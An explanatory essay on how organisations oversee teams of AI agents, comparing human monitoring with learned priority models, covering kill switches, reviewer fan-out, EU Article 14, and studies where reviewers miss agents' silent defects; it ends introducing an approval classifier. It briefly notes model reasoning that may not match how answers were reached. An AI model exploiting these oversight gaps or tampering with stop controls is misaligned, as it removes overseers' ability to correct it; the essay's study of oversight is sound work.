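| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Priorities in use | Retention 0.5, security 0.3, cost 0.2; set by the head of product on Monday at 9:00 |
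| Working on | Task A, fix the login fault; serves retention |
| Chosen ahead of | Task B, patch the library; serves security; waiting for two days |
| | Task C, remove idle servers; serves cost; hard to reverse |
| Reason | Task A has the highest value under Monday's priorities |
| What would put B first | A security weight above the retention weight |

She can see the problem without arithmetic, because the priorities are older than the breach. She could drag task B to the top, but changing the priorities themselves would be better, since other agents are probably using Monday's weights too.

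Most of these entries can come from the coordinating layer, which holds the queue and the priorities it sent out. The reason is harder to trust if the agent supplies it. Anthropic's research suggests that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the agent chose well.

A behavioural test avoids this difficulty. Baum and colleagues draw on a philosophical account of "meaningful human control", in which a system tracks a reason only if changing the reason would change its behaviour. The lead engineer can apply this definition by copying the queue into a test environment, raising the security weight and checking whether the patch moves up. If the order stays the same, the agent is not following the weights, whatever it writes about them.

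### Why people should hold the check

A better view of the agents' work would help software as much as it helps people, so it doesn't settle who should check that work. Supporters of human monitoring base their case on four things they think only people can supply.

The case for human monitoring starts with authority. An organisation's priorities are decisions rather than facts to be discovered, and it authorises particular people to make them. After a security breach, for example, someone may decide that security work comes before fixing a login fault, and accept that some customers will be annoyed. A model might have predicted that decision perfectly, but that wouldn't give it the authority to decide.

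Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the controls a firm writes for its own agents can determine what an agent is able to reach, but not the authority under which it acts. Existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it authority. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to one or more identified legal persons. That would take a good deal of new infrastructure, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions. The distinction between access and authority is still useful inside a single firm, where an agent may hold the password to the storage system although nobody decided that it should delete anything there.

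The argument from authority is sound, but it supports only the conclusion that people should set the priorities, which is less than some of its supporters want. An engineer who changes the weights at 9:45 and leaves software to apply them has fully used her authority without reviewing any actions.

The second argument for human monitoring is that people can know things the software doesn't. For the hour or so between the telephone call and the first written report, the lead engineer knows something that no file contains. Even if she wrote it down at once so that software could use it, she would still have to recognise what the news affects, and rules written earlier are a poor guide to that. Baum and colleagues imagine a researcher whose agent may decline unsolicited requests from journalists. A request then arrives from a long-standing collaborator of hers who is writing as a journalist.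 The rule was reasonable, but the collaboration is a reason not to apply it here. They argue that adding detail to the rule could not have prevented this problem, because a new fact can always change how the older ones bear on the case.

This argument works only if the person who has the latest information is also the one monitoring the agents. In a small software firm, she probably is. In a company with thousands of agents, the person who took the call may work in a different department from the reviewer watching the dashboard, and then the reviewer's information is as out of date as the software's.

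People can also reject an objective altogether. Task C is last in the queue after the breach, but an agent will still remove the idle servers after finishing the other two tasks. The lead engineer may realise that those servers hold logs that investigators will need, and forbid anyone to remove them for now. Lowering the weight on cost would not achieve this, because even with a weight of zero the task would stay in the queue and eventually run.

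Models can refuse objectives too. In the consultancy experiments by Shen and colleagues, an agent working alone declined to target the bank's poorer customers. It did so under its developer's rules, though, and only the bank's management could change the bank's profit target.

The last argument for human monitoring is that someone must answer for the result. Baum and colleagues distinguish owing an answer from deserving blame. Suppose a researcher's agent exposes a collaborator's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. On their account, she owes the collaborator an explanation even if she did everything her position required. She may be able to justify or excuse what happened, but she can't say it has nothing to do with her. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people answer for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so she would owe no answer if her judgement was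 not at fault. Baum and colleagues reply that she must answer because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against this kind of harm. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions, its provider must answer too, and each answers in full.

This gives a firm a good reason to name an owner for every agent. The owner answers for the terms she set and for how she checked the results, which does not show that she must approve the agent's actions. Baum and colleagues analyse a single person supervising one or more agents, and say the analysis would need further work to cover agents that negotiate jointly, several people sharing oversight, or a principal that is itself an institution. Many organisations with large teams of agents would involve at least one of these cases.

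### Stating reasons before the agent acts

If monitoring is the weak part of supervision, people need some other way to exercise their authority and knowledge. Baum and colleagues propose that, before the agent starts, the responsible person write a "normative agenda" setting out the reasons that should govern its work. It covers the purposes of the work and which takes priority when they conflict, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments that should guide it when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back.

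The lead engineer might write that the maintenance agent should keep the product working and secure at reasonable cost, with security first whenever attackers are exploiting a known weakness. It may never delete customer backups. The firm has promised its larger customers prompt notice of any interruption, so the agent should prefer repairs that don't cause one. It should ask her when a security task has waited more than a day. She can write this without choosing any numbers, though somebody would have to translate it into weights for software to rank tasks by the weighted sum.

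She then checks whole runs against these reasons. Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that manages a researcher's calendar to show why reading single actions isn't enough. Over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason on its own, such as a full slot. Most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher had never written down that students matter to her, and reading any one refusal would not have reminded her.

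Tasks can slip down a queue in the same way. If the maintenance agent puts a different repair ahead of the library patch every day from Monday to Friday, each choice may be defensible, but an audit of the whole week would show that the agent postponed the patch five times.

The engineer also learns what she wants from these audits. If the delay annoys her, she has found a priority that her document left out, and she can add it before the next run. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which each round of inspection improves the written reasons.

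Baum and colleagues set demanding conditions for the software. It must preserve reasons and their exceptions instead of reducing them to a list of rules. A person must be able to read the agent's runs against those reasons, so a million machine-readable justifications would fail this condition if nobody could get through them, even if all were correct. Revisions must also reach the agents quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably do not meet these conditions, and conclude that organisations should defer high-risk deployments until agents do. Their case is philosophical, and they report no trial of an organisation working this way, so how much of people's time it would take is unknown. They also acknowledge that an unsupported person would fail at it in practice.

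### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, although the duty has not yet taken effect. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

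The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where an organisation uses it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration and border cases. Baum and colleagues add that Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills. They read Article 14 as compatible with stating reasons in advance. They argue that the article would also require providers to design systems that support this practice if reacting to an agent's actions is not effective enough on its own.

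*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these rules for the first group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, this group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the postponement are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

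Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 14 would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that fixes login pages and patches libraries. The article is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it doesn't mention an organisation's priorities or the order of its tasks. A bank could comply fully while its agents did their tasks in an order its managers would hate. For supporters of human monitoring, the article is most useful as a list of the powers an overseer must have.

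### When a dashboard gives real control

Sceptics reply that a dashboard often gives only the appearance of control. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously, even for their own proposal. Written priorities, inspection records and revision histories look like control whether or not anyone has exercised it, and a firm can keep producing them as "oversight theatre". They claim only that their conditions make the pretence easier to detect, which leaves the objection largely unanswered. Whether a particular dashboard gives control depends on what its user can see and do.

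The lead engineer needs the power to reorder the queue, stop an agent before a step it can't reverse, undo finished work where possible, and refuse a task or an objective outright. She needs to be able to do all of this without waking a director first. The stop control also has to work when the agent does not cooperate. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that kill switches run on a separate control plane that the agent can't tamper with. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can itself do damage, so it matters that Article 14 calls for a safe state as well as a stop button.

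The speed at which a change of priorities reaches the agents matters as much as the engineer's formal power to make it. Suppose the firm runs forty agents and each starts a new task every ten minutes. They will start 240 tasks under the old priorities if the change takes an hour to reach them, but only about four if it takes a minute. The engineer has the same authority in both cases, but the hour's delay leaves her little control over the order of work.

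The person on duty needs to see which tasks the agents have put off, the date of the priorities they are using, and which steps are irreversible. She should also have a reading of the firm's systems that does not come from the agents. The firm can test whether this is enough with a drill. It places an urgent task low in the queue without telling her, then measures how long she takes to notice and how many other tasks start before her correction takes effect. She may still miss the task because of approval fatigue or because the queue exceeds her capacity to review it, but the drill will have shown the firm the problem.

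Real corrections also provide useful evidence. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse every override, and to use patterns of disagreement to inform monitoring, training and updates to the model or its rules. If the lead engineer has moved security patches up the queue eleven times in three months, software may be able to use that record to predict the next time.

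## The case for learning priorities from feedback

Each time a lead engineer moves a security patch up the queue, she shows how she weighs security against the tasks it moved ahead of. A firm that records these decisions can fit a model to them and predict how she would order tasks she has never seen. Supporters of learned priority mapping want a model like this to do most of the checking of how agents order their tasks.

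### From feedback to a flag

The method starts with a description of every task, such as its scores on retention, security and cost in the running example. Real systems often add other features, such as a task's deadline or whether the equipment it needs is available.

The organisation then collects feedback. The simplest kind is a comparison, in which someone says which of two tasks should come first. Re-ordering a queue gives several comparisons at once. An engineer who drags one task to the top of a queue of ten ranks it above the other nine, but does not rank those nine against each other. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) builds its training data this way from experts' choices, pairing each task an expert chooses with every task left waiting, so the experts never have to answer questions.

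Overrides need more care, because a correction may apply more narrowly than it appears to. If the engineer holds back a release because a customer is giving a demonstration that afternoon, software that treats this as a general lesson about releases will learn something false. *Structured Authority Injection* (2026), which describes a way for operators to correct AI agents, sorts corrections by what the operator knows that the model doesn't, how much of the fleet they affect, and how long they should last. Its priority overrides expire once the task or class of tasks is complete.

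Outcomes, such as customers leaving after a slow repair, arrive late and usually have several causes. They are more useful for correcting the tasks' scores than the weights, because they show how much a task such as the login fix did for retention. Comparisons help correct the weights because they show how much the manager cares about retention.

Software uses the comparisons to fit the priority weights that best predict people's choices, leaving hard constraints outside the model. It then applies the weights to each agent's queue, ranks the tasks by their weighted sums and looks for places where the agent's order differs. It can flag or correct each difference, and the decision to flag should take into account how far apart the two tasks are in value.

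### The Bradley-Terry model

People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the model has to predict probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the version that uses features, the probability that a manager puts task i before task j is

P(i before j) = σ(w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two tasks' lists of scores, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The expression in brackets is therefore the value of task i minus the value of task j. The logistic function σ turns this difference into a probability, which is 50 per cent when the tasks have equal value and rises towards 100 per cent as the value of task i increases relative to that of task j.

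Software can fit the weights one answer at a time. After each answer it moves them a little in the direction that would have made the answer more probable:

new w = old w + rate × (1 − p) × (xᵢ − xⱼ)

where i is the task the manager put first and p is the probability that the model had given to her choice. A surprising answer moves the weights further than an expected one.

Suppose the software firm starts with no feedback and gives each objective a weight of one third. Tasks A (the login fault), B (the library patch) and C (the idle servers) then tie with a value of 0.333 each. After the breach, a manager puts B before A. Because the two tasks were tied, the predicted probability of this choice, p, is 0.5. Subtracting A's scores from B's gives −0.7 for retention, 0.7 for security and 0 for cost. With a rate of 0.5, the step is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175. The retention weight falls by that amount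 to 0.158, the security weight rises by the same amount to 0.508, and the cost weight does not change.

Task B now ranks first, as it should, with a value of 0.473. But C, at 0.351, has passed A, at 0.228, and the firm wants A done before C. The manager expressed no opinion about C. A has fallen because retention now counts for less, while C still benefits from a cost weight of one third, which was only a starting guess; the firm's actual weight on cost after the breach is 0.1.

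### Choosing the next question

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the kind they are collecting would determine it. The cost weight isn't identifiable from comparisons of A with B, because neither task contributes to cost. Managers could put B before A a thousand times and the cost weight would still be 0.333. Those answers would also make the mistake about C worse, because each one lowers the retention weight again and pushes A further below C.

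The next question therefore has to involve C. Comparing C with either A or B would test the cost weight, and the model gives the same probability, 53 per cent, to B coming before C and to C coming before A. The comparison with A is more useful, because just after a breach anyone could guess that the patch (B) comes before the idle servers (C), while the order of A and C is open. If the manager puts A before C, her answer also completes the ranking, since B is already ahead of A.

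Suppose she does. The same rule gives the last column of this table.

| | Before any feedback | After "B before A" | After "A before C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention weight | 0.333 | 0.158 | 0.371 |
| Security weight | 0.333 | 0.508 | 0.535 |
| Cost weight | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.095 |
| Value of A | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.403 |
| Value of B | 0.333 | 0.473 | 0.518 |
| Value of C | 0.333 | 0.351 | 0.139 |

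After two well-chosen answers, the model ranks the three tasks in the order the firm wants. Its weights are still some way from the firm's real weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so it could misplace a fourth task unlike these three.

The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently people answer, and only the weights' values relative to one another express priorities. Multiplying all of the firm's weights by ten would leave every ranking unchanged, but it would raise the predicted probability that a manager puts B before A from 59 to 97 per cent.

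### A food charity and a maternity ward

The method has had one careful trial in a real organisation, though the organisation had no AI agents. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and passes it to groups such as food pantries. On a busy day each of its dispatchers had to match more than 100 donations to recipients. They often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the recipients were getting 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers spent a year helping the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipients build an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

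Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as poverty rate, distance from the donor and time since the last donation. Lee and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers. They used bell-curve noise, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, but this difference seldom matters much in practice. Some participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

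The participants disagreed, so Lee and colleagues combined the rankings from their models using the Borda count, which gives each possible recipient points for its place in each ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose the software firm's lead engineer wants tasks done in the order B, A, C, its head of product wants A, B, C, and its head of finance wants C, B, A. Task B wins with four points, against three for A and two for C, although only one of the three managers put it first.

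When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on the charity's past donations, it gave needier recipients more food than the dispatchers had, without increasing the distance donations travelled. A test on historical data can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. The result still bears on which data to learn from, because a model fitted to the dispatchers' past decisions would probably have reproduced their habit of choosing for convenience. Asking people to compare cases revealed what they wanted, and also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers decided.

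Gombolay and colleagues trained a model on people's decisions, using a problem closer to ordering agents' work. In a Boston hospital's labour and delivery unit, a "resource nurse" decides each patient's room and who cares for her. Seven of these nurses played a realistic simulation of the unit for two and a half hours and made more than 3,000 decisions. The model learned by comparing the options the nurses chose with those they passed over.

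Fifteen other nurses then played the simulation with the model giving advice. In one round it recommended the options it ranked highest, and in another, as a control, those it ranked lowest. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones. Many of the bad ones were feasible, so the nurses were doing more than spotting impossible suggestions. However, the simulation involved no real patients.

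Some of the good advice was rejected because the model had no feature for heart-monitoring equipment. One room had this equipment, but nobody had told the researchers, so the model sometimes sent cardiac patients elsewhere. More data without that feature would not have fixed the problem.

A missing feature can also corrupt the model's existing weights. Suppose a manager at the software firm adds a task to preserve the server logs for investigators, and puts it ahead of the patch. Preserving logs scores 0 on retention, security and cost as the firm has defined them, so the model can account for her choice only by lowering the weights that favour the patch. Starting from the last column of the table, one update cuts the security weight from 0.535 to 0.253, even though her decision was about a breach, and the login fault now ranks above the patch. Someone has to notice that the firm needs a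 fourth objective.

Pooling people's decisions can cause a similar problem. *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) gives each expert a separate profile within a shared model, because experts develop different rules of thumb. Its method outperformed earlier ones by 51 per cent on synthetic data but only 11 per cent on real data. An organisation should probably check whether its managers disagree before it fits one set of weights to all of them, because averaging two coherent sets of priorities may produce a set that none of the managers holds.

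### Monitor, scheduler or reward

A fitted model can monitor agents by comparing each agent's task order with the model's ranking and flagging differences, without changing anything. It can also schedule work by assigning each agent its next task. Or an organisation can use it as a reward to train the coordinating layer or the subordinate agents to choose tasks that the model scores highly.

The model's mistake about task C shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the firm had stopped after the first comparison, when the model wrongly ranked C above A. As a monitor, the model would have flagged an agent for fixing the login fault before removing the idle servers. A person would have reviewed and dismissed the flag and, ideally, given the model the missing comparison. As a scheduler, the model would have sent the agent to remove the servers while customers couldn't log in. As a reward,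 it would have trained the coordinating layer to favour cost-cutting across many queues, and that bias would be much harder to find and remove than a bad entry in one queue. Training also pushes an agent towards whatever scores well, including tasks that score well only because the model is wrong.

The uses also place different requirements on the agents. A monitor works with any agent whose queue it can read, including one rented from another company. A scheduler sets the order of tasks, so the firm only has to check whether the agent does the task it was given. A reward requires access to training, but trained agents may need fewer instructions. The teams studied by Shen and colleagues lost constraints when one agent wrote a shorter request for another. An agent trained on the firm's priorities could fall back on those priorities when a request omitted the constraints.

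An organisation new to learned priorities should start by using the model only as a monitor. It can run the model alongside its present arrangements for a few weeks and count how often managers agree with its flags before deciding whether to let it set the order of priorities.

### Training the coordinating layer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making well-scored actions more likely. The score is normally one number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning scores each objective separately, so a week's work might have separate scores for retention, security and cost. Masters and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling these scores. The first combines them in a weighted sum and trains for the total. The second trains a set of policies with different trade-offs and leaves someone to pick one. A policy belongs in this set if it is Pareto-optimal,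 meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

A weighted sum can miss some of these policies. Suppose one way of running the week scores 1 on security and 0 on retention, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.4 on both. All three are Pareto-optimal, and many managers would choose the third. But if the weights add up to 1, the third always totals 0.4, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more. The linear form of the Bradley-Terry model has the same limitation, unless someone adds a feature that rewards balance.

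An experiment with GPT-5 gives some reason to train a coordinator rather than just tell a capable model the priorities. Masters and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to manage 20 simulated workflows. When it reasoned about each step, it averaged 0.31 on a goal-completion scale from 0 to 1. When it only assigned every task at the start, it achieved 0.50 but scored lower on keeping to the constraints (0.48 against 0.59). Newer models may manage better without training.

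Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, found another problem with prompting. GPT-5 passed most of its work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B, a small model, relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of cost. They therefore trained Qwen3-8B as a coordinator that decides when to search the web, run code or call another model.

The training reward is a weighted sum much like the software firm's. For each attempt at a task, software records the cost, the time taken and how often the coordinator used each tool. It rescales these figures between 0 and 1 within a batch of attempts and multiplies them by weights that represent a user's preferences. Suppose a user gives low cost a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.2. If two attempts succeed, the cheaper, slower one earns 0.8 for cost and speed combined, and the faster, more expensive one earns 0.2. An attempt that fails the task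 earns nothing, however cheap it was, so success works as a hard constraint. Training then makes attempts that score above the batch average more likely.

The table compares the trained coordinator with GPT-5 on three tests: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), FRAMES (factual reasoning) and τ²-Bench (the use of software functions). The preference scores come from a separate run in which each question included an instruction about the user's preferences.

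| Test | Accuracy, trained coordinator | Accuracy, GPT-5 with basic tools | Preference score, trained coordinator | Preference score, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.1 | 35.1 | 46.7 | 34.6 |
| FRAMES | 76.3 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 62.3 |
| τ²-Bench | 80.2 | 77.7 | 79.5 | 70.3 |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the coordinator cost an average of 9.2 cents a question on the first two tests, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5, and took less than half as long. It also followed preferences better than any of the six other models Su and colleagues tested. It reads the preferences as part of each request, so a user can change them for the next task without retraining it.

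One language model wrote those preferences, as pairs of an instruction and a list of weights, and another checked that each instruction matched its weights. This matters to the present dispute because nobody inferred the weights from people's choices. The preferences also concerned matters such as cost, speed and the choice of tool, which are very different from deciding whether a security patch should delay a login fix. Su and colleagues showed that a small coordinator can learn to act on weights it is given, but an organisation still has to find out what its weights are.

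Trained coordinators from 2026 leave the same gap. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards its coordinator for task performance, low cost and plans complete enough to carry out. It does not change the subordinate agents, which would suit an organisation that rents its agents. *COLLATOR* (2026) combines task success with a bonus for using less text and a penalty for complicated team structures, and its designers set the coefficients. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) rewards only correct answers. *AOrchestra* (2026) can improve a coordinator without changing the underlying model, by having another model edit the coordinator's instructions after reading records of performance and cost.

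In *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026), a coordinator infers each agent's preferences from behaviour and assigns actions to achieve a good combined outcome for the agents. The preferences it learns are therefore the agents' rather than the organisation's.

None of these systems learns a real organisation's priorities. In 2025, Masters and colleagues suggested doing so by inferring new weights from a few of a manager's corrections, and described this as unexplored for teams of agents trained on checkable results. The case for learned priorities in agent teams therefore rests on two separate bodies of evidence. The food charity and maternity ward examples show that software can learn what people in an organisation want, and the trained coordinators show that software can act on stated weights. It is reasonable to infer that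 the two would work together, but an organisation that adopted the method today would be among the first to test this.

### What a learned check would add

The strongest argument for the method is that it can examine every decision. The firm's forty agents start 240 tasks in an hour. At two minutes per task, reviewing them would take one person eight hours, so the firm would need eight reviewers who did nothing else. Once the tasks have scores, ranking a queue of twenty on three objectives takes sixty multiplications. Producing the scores takes more computation, particularly if a language model has to process every ticket, but the amount per decision is still small. Software that checks every decision may still miss many mistakes, so it will not necessarily catch more than people do.

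A learned model also applies the same standard to every agent. With fixed weights, two agents with the same queue get the same ranking, no matter which manager is on duty or how tired she is. The inconsistencies at 412 Food Rescue suggest that this would be an improvement for some organisations. The drawback is that a wrong weight produces the same error in every queue until someone corrects it. But a repeated error is easier to trace than forty unrelated ones, and correcting the weight fixes every queue at once.

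The method can also learn priorities that nobody has written down. Gombolay and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were good at naming the features they considered but found it hard to explain how they reasoned about them. A nurse may know that she considers how busy each colleague is and how far a patient's labour has progressed, but be unable to say how she weighs one against the other. The method can learn that weighting from her decisions.

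PTIME, an earlier scheduling assistant, learned people's preferences for meeting times partly through extensive questionnaires. People accepted only 60 per cent of its suggestions after about a decade of development, while the nurses in the hospital simulation accepted 88 per cent of the good advice. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the result fits the view that watching people choose can reveal what a questionnaire misses.

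A model may do better than the people it learned from. Gombolay and colleagues also trained a model on a game in which players protect a ship from missiles by launching decoys. With 15 training examples, it beat the average human score in 12 of 16 scenarios. The model had the advantage of learning only from games in which the player had saved the ship, while the human average came from players of mixed skill. An organisation could gain the same advantage by training its model only on decisions that its managers still endorse a month later.

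### Why written rules are not enough

A firm could write its priorities down instead of learning them from feedback. Rules are easier to read than weights, a manager can change one in a minute, and nobody has to collect comparisons. Some agent systems already work this way. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) gives a language model written guidelines for sorting incoming work into three levels: low for routine maintenance, medium for standard operations, and high for important events that need timely attention. A preset bonus favours tasks already under way over new ones of equal rank.

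At the software firm, a library patch could count under these guidelines as either routine maintenance or an important event. If the language model rates both the patch and the login fault as high, the bonus puts a half-finished login fix ahead of a patch that has just arrived. This is a sensible way to avoid switching between jobs, but it is a poor response to a breach. The firm could add a rule about breaches, but it would then need others for outages, lawsuits and angry customers, and for when two of these happen together.

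Written rules can also fail to settle a decision. The lead engineer's instructions, described earlier, put security first when attackers are exploiting a known weakness and prefer repairs that don't interrupt customers. Suppose a patch closes a weakness that attackers have not yet used, but installing it would take the product offline for an hour. The first rule doesn't apply, and the second favours waiting but sets no limit on the delay. Most engineers would install the patch that night if the weakness were serious and leave it until the weekend if it were minor. A model fitted to enough of their decisions could learn roughly when they would wait, if its features include the length of the interruption and the seriousness of the weakness.

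A learned model can rank any two tasks, including pairs that no rule mentions. For unfamiliar pairs it extrapolates, and the worked example showed how wrong the result can be. The software can at least report which objectives its comparisons have tested and prompt people for comparisons that test the others, whereas a gap in a rulebook usually goes unnoticed until an agent meets a case the rules don't cover.

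Rules remain the better tool for hard constraints, such as a ban on deleting customer backups, which the firm should not leave a model to infer from experience. Lee and colleagues treated rules and comparisons as complementary even for ordinary trade-offs. Their participants could write down how much each feature should count, test the result on new comparisons, and choose whichever represented them better, that model or the one learned from their comparisons. The lead engineer could do the same with her own instructions. If her decisions imply a much higher weight on security than her document does, either the document is out of date or she has been moving patches up the queue more often than she would defend.

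## Whether people or software catch more of the agents' mistakes

Checking every decision helps only if the software recognises enough of the mistakes. The share of mistakes a check catches is roughly the share of decisions it examines times the share of mistakes it recognises in those decisions. At two minutes a task, one engineer can review an eighth of the software firm's 240 tasks an hour. If she picks them at random and recognises 80 per cent of the mistakes in them, she catches 10 per cent of all the mistakes. Software that examined every task would catch more if it recognised 11 per cent. She would do better by reviewing only the riskiest tasks, but she would need a way to identify them.

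### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers worked on this problem well before today's agents existed. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it going again.

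fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

The 1 is the agent she is dealing with, and the fraction is the number of others she can check before the first one needs her again. If each agent works for 30 minutes between 3-minute checks, she has time for ten others and can run 11. If each works for only 6 minutes between checks, she has time for two others and can run 3.

At the software firm, each agent needs a two-minute review in every ten minutes, so one person can supervise five agents (a fan-out of 8 / 2 + 1 = 5). This matches the earlier estimate of eight reviewers for forty agents. One person could supervise all forty with three-minute checks only if each agent worked unattended for almost two hours between checks.

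Neglect time depends on someone's judgement that the work is going acceptably, and that judgement can be wrong. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly but is heading into a dead end, so its speed looks excellent until it has to back out. An agent that closes tickets quickly in the wrong order looks just as good. For an ordering check, neglect time also ends whenever the priorities change. An agent that could have worked alone until noon needs attention at 9:40 if the firm learns of the breach then.

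Real teams may fall short of the formula for other reasons. An operator has to remember what each robot was doing, so interaction time grows as she takes on more robots. If she doesn't trust a robot, she interrupts it sooner than she needs to. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common earlier models overestimate fan-out.

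By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, using mathematics and simulation, that the largest manageable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. Its size depends partly on how the robots waiting for attention are scheduled. Both findings can be true if good scheduling raises the number of robots an ideal operator could handle, but real operators misjudge when each robot needs attention.

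### Developers with several agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once, most commonly three sessions at a time. The developers missed some of the most important moments, such as errors and requests for clarification, and would later find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. One said they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" by the time they got back to it.

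Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which tasks depend on one another, summarises each agent's progress and highlights agents that need an answer. Sixteen developers spent up to 20 minutes on six tickets with the dashboard, and up to 20 minutes on a comparable set without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63 per cent more tickets per minute. But they did not report significantly more control over the agents, or more success in redirecting them. They also didn't have to review any code, so the experiment shows that a dashboard helps people keep more work moving, but not whether it helps them catch mistakes.

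Part of the difficulty is that a person reads more slowly than even a single agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.

Longer tasks may make human oversight harder. The 17 people interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, so watching the agents was optional and reviewing the results afterwards was easier. Reid and colleagues write that one way systems of many agents fail is that oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

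### Mistakes that look fine

Reviewers also miss many mistakes in the work they do check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology firm run three tasks at once with a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

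In an exploratory test of three ways of displaying an agent's work, people correctly rejected 39 per cent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when they saw the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People said they often accepted a wrong answer because the process that led to it seemed reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than before.

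Confidence was a poor guide in a larger experiment too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and one coding agent to help. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They resolved 28 of these 71 defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

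Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of working with agents made no measurable difference.

The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had caught the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect, but the difference still shows how careful review reduces fan-out, the number of agents one person can run. If each agent works for 30 minutes between sessions of these lengths, the slower reviewer could run about four agents and the faster one about six.

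### A dangerous command and 1,053 testers

None of these studies gave people and software the same mistakes to find. Anthropic did, though it had an interest in the outcome. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company was about to stop asking most users of its coding agent to approve actions one by one. A classifier, here a language model, would decide whether to allow or block each action instead.

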